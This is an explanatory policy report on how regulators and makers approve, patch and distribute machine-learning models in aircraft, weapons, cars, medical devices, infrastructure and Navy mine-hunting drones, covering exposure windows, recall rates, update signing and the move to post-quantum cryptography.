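In a concept paper of March 2024, EASA asks applicants to identify threats specific to machine learning, document their protections and verify that these work. It names evasion (attacks with adversarial examples) and "oracle" attacks (probing a model with queries). EASA warns that such probing can enable worse attacks, including copying the model. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project.

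In the same paper, EASA warns that the initial protection of an AI application may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology, because no protection has proved effective in all cases. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks. The agency initially accepts supervised models only at the three lower assurance levels, and doesn't let developers lower a model's level just because it is one part of a larger system.

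The FAA has so far worked mainly through individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe one in which Collins used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at the second-lowest level. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its intended operating conditions, its training data and procedure, and test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules. The project is a helpful precedent for a first approval, but a wrong altitude suggestion is far less dangerous than a missed obstacle, and the case doesn't involve an attacker.

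Moving a model to different hardware can reopen its approval, even if the weights stay the same. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, under EASA's guidance, a change to the computer that runs the model requires an analysis of which assurance objectives to reassess. A manufacturer that replaces a chip because of a flaw in the chip's boot protection may therefore need new evidence for a model it hasn't changed.

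The rules are still changing. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, the agency released a further version of its concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also from June, says it is still uncertain how to certify such systems with confidence.

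### Weapons under Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 version of the US military's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires both kinds to go through realistic testing and to work against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. This comes closer to addressing adversarial examples than anything in the car regulations, although the directive doesn't use the term or set a minimum score.

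If a weapon's operating states change, for example through machine learning, the military has to test it again to establish that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. The testers use regression tests, automated where feasible. New weights might change what the weapon recognizes as a target but leave its modes (searching, tracking, engaging) the same. The requirement explicitly mentions machine learning, which suggests that such a patch should also be retested.

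Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior defense officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures fundamentally alter the scope of the earlier approval. A patch that lets the weapon attack a new class of vehicle would probably need a new review, while one that restores performance against a new decoy might not.

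In cases of urgent military need, the directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review, but not the legal review. Even with a waiver, someone still has to find out whether the new model works, and enemies will be trying to fool it in the meantime.

Many military models fall outside these rules because they aren't weapons, such as a program that helps a mechanic predict engine failures or one that sorts satellite pictures for an analyst. These models go through the ordinary testing for their type of equipment.

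### The EU AI Act on modifications

The AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk AI system is substantially modified. In this assessment, the maker shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if it occurs after sale, the maker did not plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

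Makers can reduce the number of new assessments by planning ahead. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the maker determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. The definition of a substantial change seems to allow planned changes to a frozen model too, since it covers only changes that the maker did not foresee or plan. A maker could plan to retrain its model every year on new pictures by a fixed procedure, but it would be harder to argue that it had planned the response to an attack that nobody had yet invented.

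The maker must also show that the system is robust. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. It requires measures appropriate to the risks but sets no minimum robust accuracy. If a known attack defeats an approved model, leaving the model unpatched could itself break the rules.

Much of the equipment discussed here lies outside this procedure. The Act excludes AI that countries use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Only a few of its articles apply directly to cars and aircraft under EU type-approval and aviation law. Those articles require the EU to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA (2026) describes its proposed specifications as a response to those requirements. The requirements include robustness,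 but the rule on substantial modifications is in a different part of the Act, so the sector rules won't automatically include it.

The full procedure matters more for infrastructure, where it covers AI safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The maker of these systems carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can therefore reassess an urgent patch as fast as its engineers can test it, but nobody independent has to review the results.

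As adopted, the Act's high-risk rules were to start on August 2, 2026, for most high-risk systems and on August 2, 2027, for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Systems sold before the starting date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This could discourage thorough repairs, since the owner of an old model avoids the new rules by leaving it unchanged.

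### Approving updates in advance at the FDA

In medicine, the FDA lets a maker get permission for future updates along with the original device. The maker describes the updates in a predetermined change control plan. An early example was Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound pictures of the heart. The FDA authorized it in February 2020 and later highlighted its use of such a plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve these plans. The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025.

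The guidance asks for three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it, and whether it will reach all devices or only some |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed criteria and release it |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and how the protocol controls them |

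Suppose the software recognizes lung disease on X-rays from two brands of scanner, and the maker expects to add a third. The plan would state which X-rays the maker will collect from the new scanner, how it will keep test patients separate from training patients, and how accurate the new version must be on all three brands. If the maker follows the plan and the new version meets every criterion, the maker can release it without another application. If the new version misses any criterion, the maker records the failure and does not release it.

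The FDA expects a plan to cover a limited number of specific changes, and the device must remain safe and effective and generally keep its intended use. A maker that departs from the plan or wants to change it may need a new application. The FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts have published joint principles that call for plans to be focused and bounded, based on risk and evidence, and transparent to users.

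The authorizations show that a safety regulator can approve a procedure for producing new weights before the weights exist. They are weaker evidence that the updates turn out well, since an authorization comes before any of the updates it permits.

Under the FDA's general software guidance from 2017, a change that only strengthens cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device is unlikely to need a new premarket submission. A corrected password check often fits that description. Retraining a model to resist altered pictures is also a security repair, but it doesn't fit because it changes how the model reads ordinary pictures.

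A further objection to using the plans for equipment under attack is that a carmaker can't describe next year's attack in enough detail to test for it, whereas a hospital can predict that it will buy a new scanner. The carmaker could promise in general terms to retrain against whatever attacks appear, but an authority that accepted this promise would be approving almost any change, which the requirement for specific changes is meant to prevent.

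Fixed test criteria are another weak point. Software that does well on a representative sample of images from a new scanner should also do well in use, unless an attacker searches for inputs the sample missed. The models that Dai and colleagues hardened against one attack often failed badly against others, so an update could pass every test in a five-year-old plan and still be easy to fool with a newer method. A plan would need to let the maker strengthen its tests without asking permission each time, but never weaken them.

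Patients and doctors benefit from knowing how a medical device may change, but publishing the list of attacks in the test collection for a weapon or a car would show an attacker which ones the maker had left out.

An authority could still approve some kinds of patch in advance. A maker could commit to keeping the network design and labels the same, adding newly discovered attacks to the training data, and releasing the patched model only if it stayed within limits on negative flips and on errors under attacks kept out of training. Guarantees built into a model's structure, like that of the malware detector MalSets, would be better still because an authority would have to check them only once, but sign readers have no obvious equivalent.

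### The cases for full review and for faster patches

Regulators have good reasons to review security patches before approving them. Angioni and colleagues found that a patch can make a model more accurate on ordinary pictures but much easier to fool, so a maker could honestly believe that a worse model had improved. A bad update also reaches the whole fleet, not just the cars that pass an altered sign. And if security patches were exempt from review, makers would be tempted to label other changes as security patches.

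Another reason is that the FAA insists that designers, not the AI, are responsible for how a system behaves, and it uses the evidence they present to hold them responsible. EASA notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates as well as to cyber threats, and wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. Neither position requires every patch to go through the same long procedure.

The engineers argue that delay is risky because the longer a review takes, the longer anyone can use a public attack on equipment that still has the old model. Reviewers may also be scarce. The FAA says it can't rely on its conventional aviation experience to oversee AI, and it has hired a chief adviser and several specialists to help. If each small correction takes months of reviewers' time, makers will probably save corrections up and release them together, which leaves each weakness open longer and makes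 each update harder to check.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *a* be the expected harm per month from the known weakness, *q* the chance that the patch has a serious flaw that a review would find, and *b* the harm per month from that flaw. Suppose a review takes *T* months. Waiting for it costs *aT*. Releasing the patch first and reviewing it afterward costs about *qbT*. The early release is better if

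*a* > *qb*,

however long the review takes. If one patch in twenty has a serious flaw, waiting makes sense only if that flaw would do more than 20 times as much harm per month as the weakness.

In practice, either choice can be better. A weakness that only its discoverers know about may do almost no harm, so *a* is close to zero and waiting for a full review does little damage. Publication can raise *a* overnight. For a car, *b* can be very large, because a flaw in reading ordinary signs affects every driver every day. The calculation also assumes that the maker can remove a bad patch as soon as the review finds the flaw. Cylance could come close to that with its connected antivirus software, but a maker whose customers have to visit a workshop can't.

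While a patched model is under review, the maker can restrict what the equipment does, for example by stopping the cruise control from raising a car's speed in response to a sign. Drivers lose a convenience, but engineers can trace the restriction's effects by ordinary methods, so it should need much less evidence than a retrained network. Aviation already has a procedure for urgent cases. When EASA finds an unsafe condition, it issues a binding order, called an airworthiness directive, that states what operators must do and by when. The order can limit how crews use a system until a repair is ready.

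Restrictions work best where the equipment can do without the model for a while. A car can stop displaying speed limits and leave the driver to read the signs. A drone that navigates by camera because an enemy is jamming its satellite signal may have no other way to navigate. Its operators would then have to choose between a model the enemy can fool and a patched one that nobody has fully tested.

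## How quickly do updates reach vehicles and infrastructure?

Tesla has sent software repairs over the air to more than 96% of the cars in each of two large recalls. In general, large carmakers fixed only about 62% of the cars they recalled in the United States between 2018 and 2022 within five quarters of a repair becoming available. There seem to be no comparable figures for industrial plants, which often have to wait for a planned shutdown to make changes. Retraining models much faster may therefore shorten the time attackers have to exploit a flaw by less than a maker expects.

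### Adding up the exposure window

The exposure window runs from a leak or discovered weakness until the last affected unit has a replacement. In that time, the maker has to find out about the problem, train a new model, test it and obtain any approval it needs, send it out, and wait for every unit to install it. The table shows these stages for an imaginary fleet, and all its numbers are assumptions.

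| Stage | Days with slow retraining | Days with fast retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 60 | 60 |
| Retraining | 180 | 6 |
| Testing and approval | 90 | 90 |
| Delivery and installation on the last unit | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 450 | 276 |

Retraining 30 times as fast shortens the window by 174 days, or 39%. After that, retraining takes up only 2% of the remaining time, so cutting it to nothing would save just six more days. Completing delivery and installation a quarter sooner would save 30. In general, if retraining takes up a share *s* of the window and becomes *k* times as fast, the new window is

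1 − *s*(1 − 1/*k*)

times as long as the old one. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. Here *s* is 0.4, so no speedup in retraining could bring the window below 60% of its original length.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Sixty days is an optimistic estimate of the time needed to notice a leak that leaves no trace. If the maker takes three years, the two totals become 1,485 and 1,311 days, and fast retraining saves only 12%. Fast retraining saves more time if the first replacement fails its tests, because repeating the retraining and testing adds 270 days in the slow case and 96 in the fast one. A maker could also train replacements in advance, as Ding and colleagues suggest, but that would save at most the six days that fast retraining still takes.

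The 120-day window also measures only how long the last car takes to get the update. If cars install it at a steady rate, the average car gets it 60 days earlier.

### Recalled cars that nobody repairs

For cars that need a workshop visit, 120 days is far too short. *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025), a report by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022, involving about 336 million vehicles. The repairs were free, and makers had to notify owners by mail. The report's 62% completion rate leaves out cars that makers reported as scrapped, stolen or exported, so most of the unrepaired 38% were probably still on the road.

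Makers repair a smaller share of cars in recalls that include older ones. They repaired 84.1% where the oldest car in the recall was no more than three years old, 62.6% where it was four to nine, and 34.2% where it was ten or more. NHTSA suggests that owners of new cars return to the dealer for warranty work and servicing, while older cars change hands and dealers lose track of them. This is a problem for frozen models because attackers have had the most time to study the oldest cars.

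Repairs offered later also seem to reach fewer cars. In NHTSA's data, makers eventually fixed about 67% of the cars when they could offer the repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, and about 45% when it took a year. In the imaginary fleet, the replacement is ready 96 days after detection with fast retraining and 270 days with slow retraining. Fast retraining might therefore get more cars repaired as well as saving time, and adding up the days doesn't account for those extra repairs. The data can't establish that delay lowers the repair rate, because recalls with long delays may differ in other ways. The Takata airbag recalls, for example, combined old cars with a shortage of parts.

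A patch for an AI model may not count as a recall. In the US, a recall begins when the maker or NHTSA decides that a car has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, but makers may not see a model's weakness as a defect. Mobileye, for example, didn't accept that a projected road sign revealed any flaw in its camera. If a maker offers a patch as an optional workshop update, without the letters a recall requires, fewer owners will probably bring their cars in.

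### Which cars can download a new model

Owners don't have to take their cars in for an over-the-air update. In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could behave unsafely at intersections. Tesla sent the fix over the air, and after eight quarters the repair rate was 96.5%, according to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*. A 2022 recall of 1,096,762 Teslas, over power windows that might not reverse after pinching someone, was also fixed over the air and reached a repair rate of 99.3%.

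NHTSA warns against comparing recalls, because vehicle age, the subject of the recall and parts shortages all affect the rates, and the Teslas were fairly new. Still, the first of these recalls closely matches the problem here, since it corrected an AI system's driving behavior. Two years later, up to 12,700 cars did not have the correction. That is a good result for road safety, but an attacker targeting one person may only need that person's car to lack the correction.

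Most other makers are some way behind. JATO's *What global adoption trends for SDVs reveal about automotive competition*, an analysis of 45 car markets, found that nearly 90% of battery-electric cars in the first half of 2026 could receive over-the-air updates, compared with about 49% of combustion cars. These figures cover new cars, and the cars already on the road are much older. If owners scrap combustion cars at the average American rate, half of those sold in 2026 that can't receive over-the-air updates will still be in use in 2041.

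A car that can update its maps or entertainment screen over the air can't necessarily replace its sign-reading model that way. The International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026) explains that conventional cars have a separate small computer for each function, such as braking or lighting. Newer designs move most functions to a few central computers, which makes it practical to update driver assistance remotely. All the car models on sale that combine such a design with extensive over-the-air capability are battery-electric, and most come from companies that make only electric cars. Many other makers have combined some functions but kept separate controllers for safety-critical ones. So the 49% figure for combustion cars probably overstates how many could download a new driver-assistance model.

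Cars with many computers are harder to update because their software versions have to work together. The update system for the Hongqi HS5, a Chinese car, had to cover 33 control units running 12 operating systems, according to an interview published by S&P Global. China has since introduced a mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and a recommended standard for over-the-air recalls, according to GlobeNewswire's *China and Global Smart Car OTA Industry Report 2025 2026* (2026).

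### Waiting for the plant to shut down

Power stations and water plants install changes in maintenance windows, which are planned periods when operators can stop the process safely. A plant that runs around the clock may have very few.

When updates must wait for a maintenance window, faster retraining gets a model installed sooner only if the model is ready for an earlier window. Suppose a plant installs changes only at a yearly shutdown, and the earlier stages take as long as in the table. The new model is then ready 330 days after the leak with slow retraining and 156 days after it with fast retraining. If the shutdown falls between those dates, fast retraining gets the model installed a year earlier. Otherwise, the plant installs it at the same shutdown either way. Those dates are 174 days apart, so the shutdown falls between them a little under half the time.

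Many operators also isolate their control networks from the internet. In guidance from December 2025, CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partner agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to AI systems without giving those systems lasting access to the network. Isolation makes it harder for an attacker to install a malicious model, but it also prevents the vendor from sending updates directly. Someone has to carry the file to each site or open a connection that the operator has approved.

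The agencies tell operators to update and validate their AI models regularly, but they set no interval, and the guidance is voluntary. They advise testing a model first on separate equipment, then on a realistic copy of the system that includes real hardware, and only then in the working plant. Simulated controllers can speed this up where the physical process doesn't matter to the test. Following this advice for every update delays patches for known weaknesses but makes accidentally stopping the water supply much less likely.

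Operators also depend on the vendor, who usually has the training data and the expertise to retrain the model. CISA and its partners advise them to settle several points by contract:

- where the product contains AI, and who supplied the model
- whether the vendor will report signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action
- whether the product works without a constant internet connection
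- when the operator can switch the AI features off

They also suggest a policy on how vendors may use a plant's data, since some operators won't want a vendor to train on it. Their reluctance is reasonable, because process data can reveal a lot about a plant, but a vendor without recent data from the plant will find it harder to correct a model that has drifted.

The agencies' advice on fallback may limit the damage more than any advice on updates. They want operators to include AI failures in their incident plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system, and to keep a record of a known good state so they can tell when to restore from a backup. If the operator of the imaginary plant switches the model off on the day someone detects the problem, attackers can exploit it for 60 days rather than for the whole window. The plant may run less efficiently until the next shutdown.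 Restoring a backup doesn't help if the weakness is in the model itself, because the backup contains the same weights.

### When support ends

All of this assumes somebody is still making updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of most products containing software to handle vulnerabilities throughout a declared support period. That period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it must be at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. Makers must keep each security update available for at least ten years after releasing it or until the support period ends, whichever is later. Most of these duties start on December 11, 2027, and products sold before then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later.

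Five years of support is short for an industrial controller that runs for 15. The Act's preamble notes that industrial control systems often stay in use much longer than other products, so a maker that declared only five years for one might have trouble justifying it. But makers still have some discretion under the Act, so an operator can't safely assume that support will last as long as the machine.

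The Act excludes cars that come under EU type approval, certified aviation products, medical devices, marine equipment, and products made exclusively for defense or national security, so it matters mainly for infrastructure. Carmakers' duties under UN Regulation 155 last as long as the cars do. Neither the Act nor the regulation helps an owner much if the supplier has gone bankrupt.

When a supplier stops making updates, its machines keep running the last model they received. An owner can keep using that model, turn the feature off, or pay for new electronics. Another firm could in principle retrain the model, but it would need the weights, the training data, the test collection and a signing key that the machine accepts. Before signing the contract, while it still has some bargaining power, a buyer could ask the supplier to deposit these with a third party, though the weights could then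 leak from there too.

Sometimes the supplier offers new models but the old computer can't run them. More robust models tend to be larger, and CISA and its partners say many plants rely on older equipment without the computing power for AI. Cars have the same problem. In January 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. Instead of replacing the computer, a maker can shrink the new model until it fits and test the smaller version separately. A maker with four generations of computer on the road could then have to patch four models to fix one flaw.

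A car can also outlast the mobile network it uses for updates. American phone companies closed their 3G networks in 2022, and cars with only a 3G modem lost their mobile connection. To receive over-the-air updates in 2044, a car sold in 2026 will need either a compatible mobile network or an owner willing to connect it to Wi-Fi.

### Faulty, malicious and outdated updates

An update channel that reaches every car in a fleet can spread faults as well as repairs. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. A car that failed in the same way would have to be towed.

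Makers usually guard against this by updating a small share of the fleet first and watching for problems. Suppose a carmaker sends a new model to 1% of its cars, waits a week, sends it to 10%, and waits another week. This adds two weeks to the exposure window of the imaginary fleet, or about 5% in the fast case, and a serious fault would reach 1% of the cars instead of all of them. The delay seems worthwhile unless attackers are already exploiting the weakness. However, the trial catches only faults that show up in everyday driving, so it would not reveal that the new model is easier to fool than the old one.

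Malicious updates are rarer but harder to stop, because they can arrive with a valid signature. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had put malicious code into genuine updates of SolarWinds network software, which as many as 18,000 customers installed. Tampering with a model could be even harder to spot, since people can't read weights the way they read code, and a tampered model that reads road signs might still label every ordinary sign correctly. A maker can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key on a separate, well-guarded machine and requiring two people to confirm that the file they sign is the one the engineers tested.

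A car that checks only an update's signature would also accept last year's model, with its weaknesses, because the signature is still valid. An attacker who gained control of the update service could then make cars reinstall a model that had already leaked. To prevent such rollbacks, the car can store the highest version number it has installed and reject anything lower.

This protection prevents the maker from simply restoring the previous version when the newest one turns out to be bad. The maker can deliberately re-sign the old weights under a higher version number, but this reopens the weakness that the update was meant to close. The car could also keep a spare copy of the previous model in case the new one fails to start, but the maker then has to decide when to delete it.

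### Signatures that have to last for decades

The maker signs each update with a secret private key, and the car checks the signature with the matching public key. Most signatures in use rely on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public one, sign their own weights and send them to the fleet. Nobody has built one that large, but a car built in 2026 may have to rely on its maker's signatures until 2044.

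Encrypted downloads are at risk sooner. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Someone who records an encrypted model download today might read the weights in fifteen years, if the method that protected the key has failed by then. Most stolen data loses value in that time, but a frozen model could still be in service.

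Standards bodies have prepared replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the change and lists code signing as the first use. Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order of June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for post-quantum signatures on the most important systems and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the whole migration. Half of the cars sold in 2026 could still be in use after 2035.

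Several announcements in late 2026 made the choice of replacement look less settled. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical basis of several of the new standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. A panel of cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs vastly more computation to break the standards themselves than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The panel expects the attack to improve, but advises organizations to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old methods much more easily. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition.

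On December 2, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptographic systems, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was valid and unrelated to Anthropic's paper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the algorithms. Carmakers therefore can't tell from these public statements whether the signatures on their updates are affected.

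The NCSC has kept its timetable, under which organizations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that people whose devices update automatically "will automatically get the uplift." Much of the equipment discussed here doesn't update automatically, so its owners will have to arrange the change themselves.

Since nobody knows which algorithm will fail first, equipment needs a way to change algorithms. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms in software, hardware and firmware while keeping systems secure and running. New schemes can fail quickly. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an Anthropic model recovered working signing keys in a few hours on one server for small test versions of HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering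 as a standard. No deployed product was affected.

CIRG also encourages combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A car could, for example, require two signatures on every update, one based on lattices and one on hash functions, so that a forger would have to break both. Post-quantum signatures are larger than today's. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current type. The extra size hardly matters next to a model file of several megabytes, but it can strain the smallest controllers.

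The hardest part to change is the secure-boot program built into the chip, which often includes the algorithm for checking the next program's signature. A maker can add a stronger check to the later software, but an attacker who can forge the signature the chip checks could load their own software before the stronger check runs. The NSA warns buyers that equipment without post-quantum protection may later need costly hardware replacement, and the secure-boot program is one part that could make this necessary.

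## What do defense programs show about protecting and updating models?

A military can update a fielded model within days if it owns the whole fleet and can reach every unit. The US Navy's Project AMMO did this in 2023 with underwater drones that look for mines. Updates had previously taken about six months. The published results cover the speed of updates, but not whether the new models were harder for an enemy to fool. Little public evidence shows how well any military model resists attack. Some evidence is surely classified, but DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is also still developing ways to test the models on equipment in service.

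### Why mine-detection models took months to update

Mine-hunting drones scan the seabed with sonar, which turns echoes into images. Sailors used to go through these images to tell explosives from fish traps. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that models on the drones now do most of this sorting, and that sailors review the images the drones send back.

These models are prone to drift, because a mine on sand looks different from one on rock or among debris. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, told Bloomberg that the bottom of the Red Sea doesn't look like the bottom off Hawaii. Enemies also deliberately change their tactics and equipment, and the models have to handle those changes too.

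Before AMMO, the Navy updated the drones' recognition software only when it serviced their hardware, according to *Mean time to effect* (2026), a post by Domino Data Lab, whose software connects the project's tools. Crews had to take a drone out of the water to load a new model. The Navy also had no good way to monitor models in use, according to the company's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*.

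The Navy and DIU asked for proposals on May 31, 2022, according to Fiddler AI. That fall, five companies received agreements to build prototypes, ExecutiveBiz reported. They were Arize AI, Domino, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. Other developers, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, make the detection models.

The five companies supply the tools for an update. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO* lists the main steps: monitoring the model in use, getting data off the drone, retraining the model, and converting it into a form the drone's chip can run. The Navy can then send the new model remotely when the drone surfaces.

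### The 2023 exercise

The main demonstration took place in fall 2023, at a Navy exercise called an Integrated Battle Problem. Commander Eli Ford, from the Navy office that manages underwater explosives disposal, said teams collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats, and returned the models to the operators. Update time fell by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

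Officials and Domino have described the improvement in different ways:

| Who gave the figure | What became faster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIU and the Navy, on the 2023 exercise | Updating the models | 6 months | A few days |
| DIU's project leader, 2024 | Deploying models to the drones | 6 months | Less than a week |
| Domino | Deploying models to the drones | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino | Retraining for a wider range of threats | 12 months | 6 days |

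The official figures for deployment match Domino's. The 12-month figure for retraining comes from Domino, which has a product to sell. It is unclear whether retraining and deployment take six days each or six days together, though Domino's reference to a "6 day cycle" suggests the latter.

Campbell also credited the AI tools with halving the time needed to search the ocean floor for mines. Missions became two days shorter and needed ten fewer sailors. These gains come both from using AI and from updating it quickly.

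### What the Navy has paid for

DIU's contracts with the five companies had a combined ceiling of $7.5 million. In 2025, Domino won a further $16.5 million through APFIT, a program that speeds up purchases of new technology. By then the project was expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*.

The next contract has a firm price of $16,596,632 for the first year, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026). Four optional years would bring the total to an estimated $99,745,337 and extend the work to April 2031. News reports value the contract at up to $99.7 million, which includes the optional years and is about six times what the Navy has committed to spend.

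The notice describes the purchase as machine-learning software for systems throughout the department and doesn't mention AMMO or mines. The connection comes from a Reuters article, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Stone, 2026), which says the contract expanded Domino's role in AMMO. The Navy was then clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, gave Stone a hypothetical example in which drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

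### Fast updates and resistance to attack

DIU gives adversarial activity as one reason for wanting quick updates. But the published results don't include any test against an opponent trying to fool the models. They don't even include how many mines the models find or how many false alarms they raise.

Learning to recognize a new mine within a week is useful, but the Navy has to know about the mine first. Monitoring software can flag pictures that look unlike the training data, but if a model confidently labels a mine as a rock, someone has to find that mine another way before the developers can correct the error. AMMO has mainly shortened the retraining and delivery stages of the exposure window, and noticing a problem may still take as long as it did before.

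Frequent updates also bring more chances to introduce new weaknesses, like those Angioni and colleagues found even in models that were more robust on average. A navy that updates its models every week would have to check each update for them. The public accounts of AMMO don't include how much of the six days is spent on testing.

Underwater drones are also easier to update than most of the equipment discussed so far. They return to the surface, the Navy owns them all, and sailors check their findings. Their fleets are also small. According to GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to 'Operate at the Wet Edge'*, the Navy had received just over 90 drones of one type, the MK 18 Mod 2, more than a decade after production began. A carmaker, by contrast, may have to update a million cars whose owners don't have to cooperate.

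The Navy is also putting AI on larger equipment. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes a sonar system for finding submarines that operators can retrain rapidly. The Navy and Lockheed Martin demonstrated it at a multinational exercise in summer 2026. Five destroyers will get AI that detects other vessels, according to Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026). Arleigh Burke-class destroyers usually serve for 35 years or more.

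The Navy adopted an AI strategy in July 2026. According to Domino, its key measure is the time from collecting raw data to achieving an effect in an operation. This gives program managers an incentive to update models quickly, but they would need a separate measure, such as the errors models make under attack, to have the same incentive to make them robust.

### What upkeep costs

Quick updates need people to collect data, label it and check the results for as long as the equipment is in service. In *Planning for AI Sustainment*, Cruickshank and Kohtz (2024) estimated what this work would cost for a hypothetical target-recognition model on Army vehicles. They presented it at the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition symposium, as they had their earlier paper on who should retrain military models.

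Their formula multiplies the hours each task takes by the hourly rate of the person who does it, then adds up the results for all tasks and models:

cost = Σ<sub>*m*</sub> Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*m*,*i*</sub> × *h*<sub>*m*,*i*</sub>,

where *r*<sub>*m*,*i*</sub> is the hourly rate for task *i* on model *m*, and *h*<sub>*m*,*i*</sub> is the number of hours over the period in question.

In their example, a brigade goes to a large training center once a year, where the scenery differs from its home base and the model needs retraining. Their estimates for contractors give these costs for one visit:

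| Task | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | 40 | $80 | $3,200 |
| Collecting and labeling data | 320 | $75 | $24,000 |
| Monitoring the data | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |
| Monitoring the model | 160 | $80 | $12,800 |

Retraining makes up only 6% of the $52,800 total, so faster retraining would save very little. Labeling costs more than seven times as much as retraining. Once a year, the brigade would also need a senior data scientist for about 180 hours, at $120 an hour, to renew and certify the model.

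Using contractors for nine brigades over 20 years would cost about $30.2 million. Having soldiers do most of the routine work would save nearly $11.6 million. A captain and a staff sergeant at brigade headquarters would run the updates. They would receive data from the vehicles at least once a day, over the Army's networks or on storage devices sent with supply deliveries.

Cruickshank and Kohtz say their figures are illustrative and that certification time in particular could vary wildly. Their list of tasks doesn't include testing the model against deliberate attacks or replacing it after a leak, so a brigade facing a capable enemy would probably need a larger budget. Moving training data and retraining tools closer to the fighting also gives the enemy more to capture, and the estimate has no separate item for protecting them.

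Soldiers can do this work only if the contract allows it. In their earlier paper, Cruickshank and Kohtz cite a RAND study in which vendors labeled technical data as proprietary and the government typically gave in to avoid a court case. They advise program offices to negotiate at least "government purpose rights", which let the government use the material for its own purposes and have other contractors work on it. Without these rights, a military unit might have to wait for the original vendor even if its own staff could retrain the model.

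### The 30-day target for new models

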